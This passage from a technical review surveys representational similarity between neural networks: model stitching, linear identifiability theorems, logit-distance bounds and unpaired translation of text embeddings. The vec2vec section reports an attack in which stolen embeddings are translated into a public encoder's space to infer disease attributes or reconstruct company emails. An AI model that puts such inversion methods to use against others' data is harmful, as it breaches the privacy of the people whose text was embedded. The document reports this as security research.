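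The results also undermine the claim that stitching can show which of two representations is better. Plugging the colour-only network into the digit network raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and plugging the digit network into the colour-only one raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%. If a rise in accuracy meant that the plugged-in representation was better, each would be better than the other. Joining the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so the connector must do more than translate.

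The first experiment followed the usual stitching procedure. Both networks could solve the task on the images used for the connector, and the high accuracy did not reveal that one used colour and the other shape. A defender of stitching could fairly object to the other experiments, because nobody would normally compare a network with random noise or train a connector to call a 7 an 8. But researchers often don't know which cues their networks rely on, so they can't tell whether their own comparisons have the same problem as the first experiment.

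The older results still provide some evidence of shared content, but how much depends on the layer. At the very start, the network has done little to the image, and even an untrained sender can sometimes be joined successfully. Near the end, the sender has already sorted the images by class, so the connection only needs to relabel the classes. The best evidence therefore comes from the layers in between, where untrained senders fail and the classes are not yet clearly separated. Lenc and Vedaldi's ImageNet sender did well there, adding only 3 points of error up to the fourth layer.

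How varied the output is also matters. A connector has to produce only ten suitable activations for a classifier with ten classes, but far more for a network that writes captions. Relabelling is therefore a less plausible explanation when a linear map from an image network lets a language model caption photographs. The same applies to linear maps that transfer probes and steering vectors between language models.

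### Fitting the connector to the receiver's activations

The simplest fix is to match the activations directly, which doesn't require gradual training if the map is linear. If X contains the sender's activations for a set of inputs and Y contains the receiver's, the best map is X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. This calculation doesn't use the labels, so the connector can't learn an arbitrary pairing from them.

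Direct matching gives lower accuracy than task-loss matching. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights. In a 20-layer ResNet, task-loss matching came close to the receiving network's own accuracy at nearly every layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but its accuracy collapsed at several others. At the later layers, a rotation did as well as an unrestricted linear map, which is encouraging for translation.

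Direct matching can fail even when the content is there, because it penalizes errors in all directions equally. A small error in a direction that the later layers depend on may change the answer, while a large error elsewhere may not matter. Lenc and Vedaldi had already seen a sign of this when they fitted maps to undo the effect of flipping an image. From the third layer on, maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely, but maps trained on the task gave more accurate classifications. So success with direct matching is stronger evidence of similarity than success with task-loss matching, but failure with direct matching is weaker evidence of a difference.

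Balogh and Jelasity found that when a directly matched connector gave high accuracy, their detectors also classified its outputs as normal. They then ran the kind of test that Ding and colleagues had used on similarity scores, which checks whether a score changes when a probe's accuracy changes. Over two tests, two network designs and three datasets, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 when the score was the accuracy of directly matched networks, and between 0.63 and 0.99 when it was CKA. The distance after the best rotation, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, showed no significant correlation in one case.

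Matching activations directly prevents arbitrary pairings, but it can't separate two cues that always occur together. If colour and shape always agree in the images used for fitting, the connector can map each colour to the centre of the receiver's cluster for the corresponding digit. In late layers, where the clusters are tight, this is close to the activation the receiver would have computed.

### Testing what the sender ignores

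*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) addresses this by testing which differences between images the sender ignores. If two networks use the same information, images that one represents identically should also have similar representations in the other.

For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activation at the cut is almost the same as for the original. They then train the connector on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and test the joined network on real images.

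If the sender uses only colour and the receiver uses only shape, the synthetic image for a picture of a zero on red might be a red square with no digit. The sender's activation is the same for both images, but the receiver's response to the square is unrelated to zeros, so a connector trained to reproduce that response will give poor results on real digits. If both networks used shape, the synthetic image would have to contain something like a zero, and the connector would learn the right response. The method doesn't work if the connector learns from the true labels, because the synthetic image keeps the label "zero" and the training never uses the receiver's response to it.

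Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network as the receiver. One sender had been trained on photographs with an added coloured pixel that indicated the class, and it did only slightly better than chance on normal photographs. It still scored as highly similar to the receiver in the deep layers under standard stitching, with both direct matching and task-loss matching. With the synthetic images, agreement for this sender quickly fell to chance. As one would expect, agreement fell less for a sender trained without labels, less again for one that differed only in its starting values, and least for the receiver joined to itself.

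In a second check, they added class-revealing pixels that neither network had seen in training. Standard connectors learned to exploit these pixels. The new method greatly reduced this, often to almost nothing. The new method also changed an earlier conclusion about robust networks, which are trained to withstand adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes). Under standard stitching, robust networks had appeared similar to ordinary ones. Under the new method, robust networks resembled each other more than they resembled ordinary networks, and more than ordinary networks resembled each other.

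The test may be too strict. The synthetic images can look very strange, and ordinary networks often respond to strange images idiosyncratically. Two networks might use the same information on every real photograph and still score lower on this test. Athanasiadis and colleagues checked that the synthetic images preserve what the sender uses, since connectors trained on them with true labels worked about as well as before. But this doesn't show that the receiver's response to the images is a fair basis for comparison. They acknowledge that there is no agreed true value of similarity to check the results against, and they tested only image classifiers.

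### Swapping one variable at a time

Ordinary stitching replaces the receiver's entire activation. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) replaces only the part that encodes a chosen variable. Suppose two networks each count the objects in a sequence, and the first has counted three while the second has counted five. If they store the count in compatible ways, moving just the count from the first network to the second should make the second continue as if it had counted three.

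The method fits a separate rotation for each network, along with an overall scale, so that the variable occupies the first few coordinates. It then swaps those coordinates and rotates back:

h_new = Q_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A ]

Here h_A and h_B are the two activations, Q_A and Q_B are the rotations with their scales, and D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the rotations until the network's output after a swap is correct for the new value. The training swaps go in both directions between the networks and also between two inputs to the same network. The final score is the accuracy on new swaps in the direction where accuracy is lowest.

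Grant compared this with stitching on a task in which a network receives 1 to 20 objects and must then produce the same number of responses. The networks were GRUs, which carry a running state from one step to the next. Stitching was almost perfect even when the connector could use only two directions, whereas the swaps needed about four.

Stitching is an easier test to pass than swapping, for two reasons. Its connector may use parts of the sender's state that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour, whereas the swaps within each network push the swapping method towards directions that the network itself relies on. Stitching also overwrites the receiver's whole state, so it needs to find only one state that works for each outcome, without having to handle the ordinary variation in the rest of the receiver's state. A swap has to work with that variation left in place.

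The method can detect differences that similarity scores miss. When Grant compared GRUs with small transformers on the counting task, their hidden states were fairly similar by CKA and RSA, but swaps between them mostly failed. Earlier work had found that such transformers count the objects again at every step instead of storing a running total, so changing the state at one step has little effect. In another comparison, some GRUs had learned to round the count and others to give its remainder after division by four. Each had a number variable that could be swapped within the network, but swaps with the ordinary counting network worked less well, so the networks apparently stored numbers in different ways.

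In a small test on language models, Grant fine-tuned copies of a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or nontoxic. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but swaps between two nontoxic models did not work significantly better. The test used three copies of each kind, so it is only a first indication that the method could help identify a misaligned model.

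Most of the other tasks were very simple, and Grant notes that the method can't guarantee that a swap leaves out all irrelevant activity. The method also tests how a network uses a variable, not what in the input determined its value. One network could identify a digit by its background colour and another by its shape, and swapping the digit variable between them might work perfectly as long as colour and shape indicate the same digit. Detecting the difference would require inputs where they conflict, such as a zero on the background colour used for ones.

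## Whether equal outputs force equal representations

Smith and colleagues showed that two networks can give the same answers while relying on different information. But an answer is only a small part of a network's output. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models assign the same probabilities for every text, and the vocabulary is varied enough, a single matrix maps one model's final layer to the other's.

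### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers models that compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the final layer's activation, g(y) is a vector the model has learned for the label y, and the dot is the inner product. The sum runs over all labels. In a language model, x is the text so far and the labels are the possible next tokens.

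Suppose two models each have M neurons in their final layer and give every label the same probability for every input. If they also meet a diversity condition, there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x, where f and f′ are the final-layer representations of the first and second models. The earlier layers can have any design.

The diversity condition requires the label vectors to differ in enough directions. When one label's vector is subtracted from all the others, M of the resulting vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A model therefore needs at least M + 1 labels. If the condition holds, every direction in the final layer affects the output.

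The proof has four steps:

1. For any label y, subtract the reference label's log-probability from that of y. The sum in the denominator is the same for both labels, so it cancels, leaving (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x), where y₀ is the reference.
2. The models have equal probabilities, so this quantity is the same in both. That gives one linear equation connecting f(x) and f′(x).
3. Collect M labels whose difference vectors are independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
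4. Since L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix in front of f′(x) depends only on the label vectors, so it is the same for every input.

For example, suppose two models have two final neurons and three labels. The reference vector is (0, 0) in both. The other label vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in the second. If the activations are (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), equal outputs require a₁ = 2b₁ and a₂ = b₁ + b₂. An activation of (3, 1) in the first model must therefore correspond to (1.5, −0.5) in the second. With only two labels, there would be no second equation and b₂ could be anything. For the same reason, the output of a classifier that only tells cats from dogs doesn't show whether it also stores the setting.

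### What the matrix preserves

A linear probe transfers exactly. If a weighted sum w·f(x) detects a property in the first model, then (Aᵀw)·f′(x) gives the same number in the second. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) contains a version of the theorem with affine maps and uses it to argue for a particular choice of probes. Steering at the final layer also transfers. Adding a vector v to the second model's activation has the same effect on the output as adding Av to the first's, because the label vectors change to compensate for A.

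Equal outputs don't guarantee equal distances between activations. Dividing one coordinate of every activation by ten and multiplying the same coordinate of every label vector by ten leaves all the outputs unchanged. In the pet example, doing this to the coordinate for setting changes which photographs are nearest neighbours. Balestriero and LeCun likewise prove that next-word prediction determines a representation at best up to an invertible linear map. The theorem therefore supports translation between networks, but not the Platonic claim that they share a table of inner products.

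### Which models meet the conditions

Most modern language models can satisfy the diversity condition easily. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 final neurons and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and GPT-3, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B also have far more tokens than final neurons. Many image classifiers fail the condition because they have too few labels. A standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 final neurons but only ten labels, so its outputs provide nine equations for 512 unknowns. Most of the stitching experiments used such classifiers, which can produce the same outputs from very different representations.

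No two separately trained language models have exactly equal outputs, however, and models with different vocabularies don't even share a set of labels. Roeder and colleagues therefore tested how closely real networks approach the ideal. They compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, discarding the weakest directions and then computing canonical correlations. The final layers were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. In small image networks, the correlation rose with the amount of training data and as width increased from 64 to 8,192 hidden neurons.

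The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, because the rest of the network connects them to the output nonlinearly. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker result for these layers. If the outputs are fixed and the later layers never stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L, the activations at the earlier layer are determined up to a rotation and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1. If the later layers discard information, no finite L satisfies this condition, because they send different activations to the same point. The condition is also hard to check in real networks.

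Nelson and colleagues also compared two training runs of Pythia-160M. After the best reordering of neurons, the average error was 0.219 times the diameter of the representation. A rotation reduced it to 0.150 and an unrestricted linear map to 0.131. The linear map therefore removed only 40% of the error left by reordering, though they call the linear agreement excellent. The small gap between the rotation and the linear map suggests that the two runs differ little by stretching, although the theorem allows any amount of it. Rotations also nearly suffice in experiments with steering vectors.

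### Close outputs with very different representations

Training usually reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data's probabilities and the model's. This is the average of log(p/p′), with each label weighted by its probability p. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that two models can have a tiny KL divergence without satisfying the theorem's conclusion even approximately.

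The construction starts with a model whose label vectors all have the same length and whose activations form one cluster around each label vector. The second model has the same label vectors but assigns them to different labels, and each cluster moves with its label. Each input's activation is still close to the right label vector, but the clusters have new neighbours, and no linear map can undo some of these rearrangements. Lengthening all the label vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers without moving any activation. In a simulation, as the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their activations never exceeded 0.001.

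This can happen because the KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely labels. Suppose one model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.998 for cat, 0.0019 for dog and 0.0001 for truck, and another model swaps the last two. Their KL divergence is only about 0.005. If the two small probabilities become ten times smaller in both models, it falls to about 0.0005. But the first model still gives dog 19 times the probability of truck, and the second does the reverse. The proof of the theorem recovers the activation from these ratios.

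Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10. In one network, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. The networks also had only two final neurons, which forces ten clusters into a plane where each has few neighbours. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and representations, so the worst case may be uncommon in large models.

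### A distance that gives a guarantee

A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. The inner products f(x)·g(y) are called logits, and one can shift them so that they average zero over the labels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the distance d between two models by

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u(x) and u′(x) are the models' lists of logits. In the photograph example, d is about 4.2, and it stays there when the small probabilities shrink. They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the final layers is at least

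1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their M directions. If some direction in the final layer hardly affects the logits, μ is small and the guarantee is weak. They also prove that if a linear probe can read a concept from one model, a small d limits how much worse the best linear probe on the other model can be.

A small KL divergence does limit d if no label's probability is ever below some value τ, but the limit is

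d² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a d² of more than 23,000.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical effect with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified images of birds from 33 species, and a linear probe could also predict an attribute, such as crest colour, from the teacher's ten final neurons. The researchers trained some students to minimise the KL divergence to the teacher and others to minimise the difference in logits.

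| Network | Accuracy on species | Accuracy of attribute probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Logit student (absolute differences) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Logit student (squared differences) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give about 0.03. The KL student therefore matched the teacher at naming birds but lost almost all the information about the attribute that a linear probe could read. An attribute probe moved from the teacher to this student would recover almost nothing, and the student's accuracy on species would not reveal this loss.

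The loss function may not fully explain these results. The logit students reached a lower KL divergence to the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so the KL students had not minimised it as far as possible. Better training might have preserved more of the teacher's representations. Matching logits also has a drawback, since a teacher's probabilities for unlikely labels may be mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models, and they note that others have found strong linear similarity in networks trained with the usual loss. Something besides the loss, such as the early stages of training, may keep real networks similar.

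### Objectives that fix everything but a rotation

Some training objectives constrain representations more than next-word prediction does. Balestriero and LeCun prove their result for JEPAs trained with whitening, which requires every direction in the representation to have a variance of 1 and different directions to be uncorrelated. Stretching a direction would change its variance, so the representation can only be rotated.

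Under this rule, the network must find k uncorrelated quantities that change as little as possible between related inputs. These quantities are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix that records how often training pairs one scene with another. A JEPA for images and one for text with the same pairing matrix will therefore find the same quantities, provided the k-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one. If those eigenvalues are equal, two quantities qualify equally well as the k-th, and each network could pick a different one.

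If the pairings differ, the error after the best rotation is at most 2√2/δ times the size of the difference between the two matrices, where δ is the gap. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the error never exceeded 18% of this limit. Balestriero and LeCun also measured how much of a text model's representation depends on the scene rather than the wording of a caption. In the 32 strongest directions, the scene accounted for 80% in a JEPA trained on different captions of the same image and 61% in a next-word model.

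Their experiments used a different rule, which pushes the activations towards a bell-shaped distribution. They assumed, without proof, that the best solution is still unique up to a rotation. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. In the smallest example, there are two scenes, each with two descriptions, and the network outputs a single number. If both descriptions of a scene get the same output, the network can produce only two values, which fit a bell curve badly. Outputs of 1.3 and 0.1 for one scene and −1.3 and −0.1 for the other fit the curve better, although the two descriptions of each scene then get different outputs. The total loss is below 0.369, compared with at least 0.417 for any network that gives both descriptions of a scene the same output. Swapping the two outputs for one scene in a best solution gives an equally good network that no rotation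 can match to the first.

The effect may be small in practice. In a version with 512 dimensions and whitening, Xu proves only that the mean squared error after the best rotation exceeds 0.0003 per coordinate, where each coordinate has a variance of 1. Another of Xu's results is probably more important for language models. When the next token depended on the wording as well as the scene, a JEPA that mostly ignored the wording made worse predictions than a next-token model. A network that generates text therefore benefits from keeping details that no image model could share.

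### Hard tasks and redundant networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that difficult tasks have few solutions, so networks that solve them without waste must be alike inside. They begin with two networks whose activations are related by one affine map just before a ReLU step and by another just before the next. Each ReLU neuron creates a kink in the next layer's response where its input crosses zero. An affine map can't remove a kink, so each kink in one network must coincide with a kink in the other, and the neurons responsible must match one to one, apart from scale.

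The argument applies only to neurons that the task uses. A neuron is used if some inputs fall on each side of its boundary and the next layer depends on its output. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the fewest used neurons a layer needs to reach a given loss. If a task needs at least 800 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 80% of the layer's neurons must have a match.

A further theorem requires an affine map between two networks only at the last layer, which Roeder and colleagues' result could supply. If the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron duplicates what others compute, the match extends back through the earlier layers one at a time. There are exceptions, but randomly chosen weights would almost never produce one. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends towards the exceptions.

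The approximate version of this theorem may be too weak to use on deep networks, because a small mismatch at the output can grow with each layer backwards. If the error doubled at each layer, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the growth factors for real networks. For transformers, they predict that neurons and attention heads inside the layers will match, but that residual streams will agree only up to an affine map, as expected given that the residual stream can be rotated freely.

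Kumar and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, hypothesising that ordinary training leads to "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent influence each other. Two networks can then produce the same output with very different internal organisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that such representations may be equivalent on the observed data but behave differently when someone intervenes on them. A translation map fitted to ordinary activations could miss this difference completely.

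The hypothesis doesn't contradict the linear identifiability theorem, which doesn't cover how the earlier layers compute the final activation. It does conflict with the assumption of minimality, because Kumar and colleagues describe the fractured pieces as redundant. Yamins and Nayebi respond to the general worry about wasted neurons by arguing that larger language models keep improving, so the added neurons must be useful. That makes it unlikely that most neurons are idle, but a network could improve with size and still contain many duplicates.

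One could measure the redundancy by removing neurons from a layer, or retraining the network with a narrower layer, until the loss rises. If a layer of 1,000 neurons could do equally well with 300, the theorem about difficult tasks would guarantee a match for at most 30% of the original neurons.

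## Whether a translation can be learned without matched examples

Most methods for fitting a translation map need matched examples, meaning inputs that both networks have processed. But if two representations have the same shape, a method should be able to align them with only a few matched examples, or none. Success without matched examples would be strong evidence of shared structure, because no method can learn an arbitrary pairing from data that contains no pairs.

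### From dictionaries to unmatched word vectors

The idea comes from research on word vectors, the lists of numbers that a model learns for individual words from the text around them. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) found that the word vectors of different languages have similar geometry. They used a dictionary of known translations to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to another's.

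Suppose the rows of X are the vectors of the words in the dictionary, and the rows of Y are the vectors of their translations. The linear map with the smallest squared error, ‖XW − Y‖², is the X⁺Y used in direct matching, which can be written as

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

if XᵀX has an inverse, which requires at least as many words as there are numbers in each vector.

For a rotation the solution is different. The squared error expands to ‖XW‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so only the last term depends on W. The singular value decomposition splits XᵀY into a product UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The error is then smallest for

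W = UVᵀ

In the pet example, X is network A's activations and Y is network B's. XᵀY has the rows (2.83, 2.83) and (−2.83, 2.83), which is 4 times the rotation with the rows (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so that rotation is the solution. It maps A's indoor cat at (1, 1) to B's at (0, 1.41).

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, learned the map without a dictionary. They trained a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish mapped vectors from real vectors of the target language, and adjusted the map until the discriminator could no longer tell them apart. They then treated the closest word pairs as dictionary entries and fitted a rotation to them.

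A discriminator compares the two clouds of vectors only as wholes, so it can accept a wrong map. In the pet example, each network's four kinds of photograph form a square. Eight rotations and reflections fit one square exactly onto the other, but only one is right. Suppose 40% of the photographs show indoor cats, 30% outdoor cats, 20% indoor dogs and 10% outdoor dogs. These proportions single out the right map if the second network's photographs have the same mix, but can single out a wrong map if the mix is different.

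This may partly explain why the approach failed in later tests on distant languages and on vectors learned from different kinds of text, reported in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018).

Balestriero and LeCun prove that the averages and covariances of unmatched data can't determine the rotation between two representations, so it has to be inferred from finer features of the data's shape, such as clusters. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) argues that the problem is well posed only if the distances between inputs are the same in both representations. These distances seem to match only roughly between vision and language models, so learning without pairs probably should work much better between two text models than between text and images.

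### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

With a few matched examples, one can avoid fitting a map at all. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2023), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, chose a set of anchors, which are inputs that both networks process. They then replaced each activation with a list of its similarities to the anchors' activations:

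r(x) = [sim(f(x), f(a₁)), …, sim(f(x), f(aₖ))]

Here f(x) is the activation for input x, a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, and sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two activations. The receiving decoder has to learn its task from such lists instead of raw activations. It can then take lists from another network without further training.

Suppose the anchors are an indoor cat, an outdoor cat and an indoor dog, and the new input is a photograph of a cat in a doorway. Its activation is (1, 0) in network A and (0.71, 0.71) in network B. The last column is for a copy of A in which differences in setting are a tenth as large.

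| Anchor | Cosine in A | Cosine in B | Cosine in the shrunken copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor cat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| Outdoor cat | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
| Indoor dog | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.995 |

A decoder built for B's lists would produce the same caption from A's, because the lists are identical. It might produce a different caption from the shrunken copy, even though that copy has lost no information. Relative representations therefore work only to the extent that two networks share the same angles. They also keep at most one number per anchor, so using three anchors to describe an activation of 768 numbers discards most of it.

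Other methods combine a few matched pairs with a large amount of unmatched data. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) first fits a linear map on a small number of matched images and captions, then refines the alignment on unmatched ones.

### How vec2vec works

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings without any matched pairs. A text embedding is a single list of numbers that an encoder model produces for a whole text, usually for search. The motivation was security. Someone who steals a database of embeddings may not have the encoder that produced them, but could try to translate them into the space of a publicly available encoder.

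Each encoder gets an input adapter A, which sends its embeddings into a shared space, and an output adapter B, which leads back out. A network T processes everything in the shared space. To translate from encoder 1 to encoder 2, vec2vec computes

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

and using B₁ in place of B₂ returns an embedding to its own space. The adapters and T are all small neural networks, so the translation can be nonlinear. Training combines four objectives:

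- Adversarial: discriminators should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, or the two encoders' embeddings from each other in the shared space.
- Reconstruction: an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should be unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: an embedding translated to the other encoder's space and back should be unchanged.
- Geometry: similarities between pairs of embeddings should survive translation.

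A translator could turn every cat into a dog and back into a cat and still satisfy cycle consistency. The geometric objective rules out many such errors, but not those that preserve all similarities. When Jha and colleagues removed either objective, or the discriminators in the shared space, the translator no longer retrieved the right text for one difficult pair of encoders.

Each translator was trained on two separate sets of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Less data can be enough, since a translator trained on a million embeddings from one encoder and 50,000 from the other still ranked the right text first 81% of the time, compared with 92% with a million from each. With 10,000 from the second encoder, it did so 1% of the time.

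### What vec2vec achieved

Jha and colleagues translated each test text's embedding and compared the result with the second encoder's embeddings of 8,192 texts. They report the average cosine similarity between the translation and the true embedding, how often the true embedding was the closest ("top-1"), and its average rank, which would be about 4,096 with random guessing. The simplest baseline uses the original embedding unchanged. Another matches the two sets of embeddings by optimal transport, and has an advantage because both sets come from the same texts.

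The last two columns of the table show translators trained on Natural Questions but tested on 800 tweets and on 8,192 medical records.

| Translation | Unchanged, top-1 | Cosine | Top-1 | Rank | Tweets, top-1 | Medical, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE → Stella | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE → E5 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 5.19 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Granite → GTR | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
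| GTR → E5 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| CLIP → Granite | – | 0.74 | 0.72 | 4.46 | – | – |
| GTE → CLIP | – | 0.62 | 0.00 | 3,233 | – | – |

GTE, Stella and E5 all build on the same earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings are compatible without translation, so success between them is weak evidence that a translation can be learned without matched examples. The results for pairs involving GTR or Granite, which build on other models, are much stronger evidence. For these pairs, neither baseline did better than chance at finding the right text. Translation worked less well with CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and barely worked from GTE to CLIP.

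Performance on medical records depended heavily on the pair of encoders. For encoders built on different models, the top-1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.60. With 8,192 candidates, even 0.01 is far above chance, but it is too low to be of much use for finding a particular record.

Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a translation identifies the right text. For GTR → E5, the cosine was 0.83 on Natural Questions and 0.82 on medical records, although the top-1 score fell from 0.84 to 0.01. For Granite → GTE, optimal transport reached a cosine of 0.85 with an average rank of 2,680, while vec2vec reached 0.87 with an average rank of 1.18. The likely reason, given in *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), is that all of an encoder's embeddings share a large component, their average, which accounts for about 30% to 70% of a typical embedding's length. A translation can therefore have a high cosine even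 if it gets everything specific to the text wrong.

Jha and colleagues also tested what an attacker could learn from translated embeddings. For each medical record, they selected the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, whose embeddings were closest to the record's translated embedding, and counted a success if at least one was correct. The success rate was 9% to 36% between encoders built on different models, compared with 76% to 100% when a single encoder embedded both the records and the descriptions. Untranslated embeddings succeeded 3% to 20% of the time, and did at least as well as translated ones for two of the 14 encoder pairs. When the task was to identify the topics of tweets, translated embeddings did about as well as real ones, but neither gave a correct topic on the first guess more than 38% of the time.

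They then used an existing tool to reconstruct texts from the translated embeddings of 50 company emails. For some pairs of encoders, a language model judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions leaked information about the original. This is a low bar, because a reconstruction counted if it revealed anything at all. One message about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a garbled sentence about an "upcoming expense statement". A leak like that could still matter to someone whose embeddings were stolen, but it is far from recovering the email.

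Training was also unreliable. Of 15 runs with different starting values, 14 reached a top-1 score of 0.8 for two related encoders, but only 3 reached it for two unrelated encoders. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs, but an attacker without matched examples would have no direct way of knowing which run was best.

### A linear map works better

Dar's method, mini-vec2vec, replaces the adversarial training with a search for matching clusters:

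1. Subtract the average from each encoder's embeddings and scale them to the same length.
2. Divide each set into 20 clusters, and compute the similarities between the cluster centres within each set.
3. Find the pairing of centres that makes the two tables of similarities agree best. Repeat this and the previous step 30 times on new clusterings.
4. Use the paired centres as anchors. Describe every embedding by its similarities to them, and pair it with the average of the 50 embeddings from the other encoder that have the most similar descriptions.
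5. Fit a rotation to these provisional pairs, then repeatedly apply the map, look for better pairs and refit.

The final map averages several rotations, so it is linear but not exactly a rotation. On the same 20 translations between text encoders, the top-1 score was between 0.96 and 1.00. The score for GTR → E5 rose from 0.84 to 0.98, and for E5 → GTR from 0.82 to 0.96. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. It also needed only 60,000 texts instead of two million. For GTR and GTE, Dar had to use 30 clusters because 20 often gave a worse solution. That choice would be hard to make without pairs to check the results.

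A near-rotation is better evidence of shared structure than vec2vec's own results, because it has much less freedom than a nonlinear translator. It also agrees with the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, in which rotations connected different language models.

A later rerun supports mini-vec2vec but not vec2vec. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) tested both on ten translations between the same encoders. It measured the misranking rate, which is the average share of wrong candidates that are closer to the translation than the right one. A perfect translation scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over five runs per pair, mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003 and vec2vec 0.41. Vec2vec did best on Stella → GTE, with a score of 0.14. This corresponds to a rank of about 1,143, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported a rank of 1.

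Reporting averages instead of the best run explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because Jha and colleagues found that training was stable for related encoders such as Stella and GTE. The rerun also used a quarter as many passages per encoder. Whatever the cause, the case that text embeddings can be translated without pairs now depends mostly on the linear methods.

### Matching images to words blindly

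The first attempts to translate between images and text without matched examples were much more limited. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged a vision model's activations over all the images in a category and a language model's activations over descriptions of the category. They then looked for the pairing of image categories with text categories that made the similarities between categories in the vision model agree best with those in the language model.

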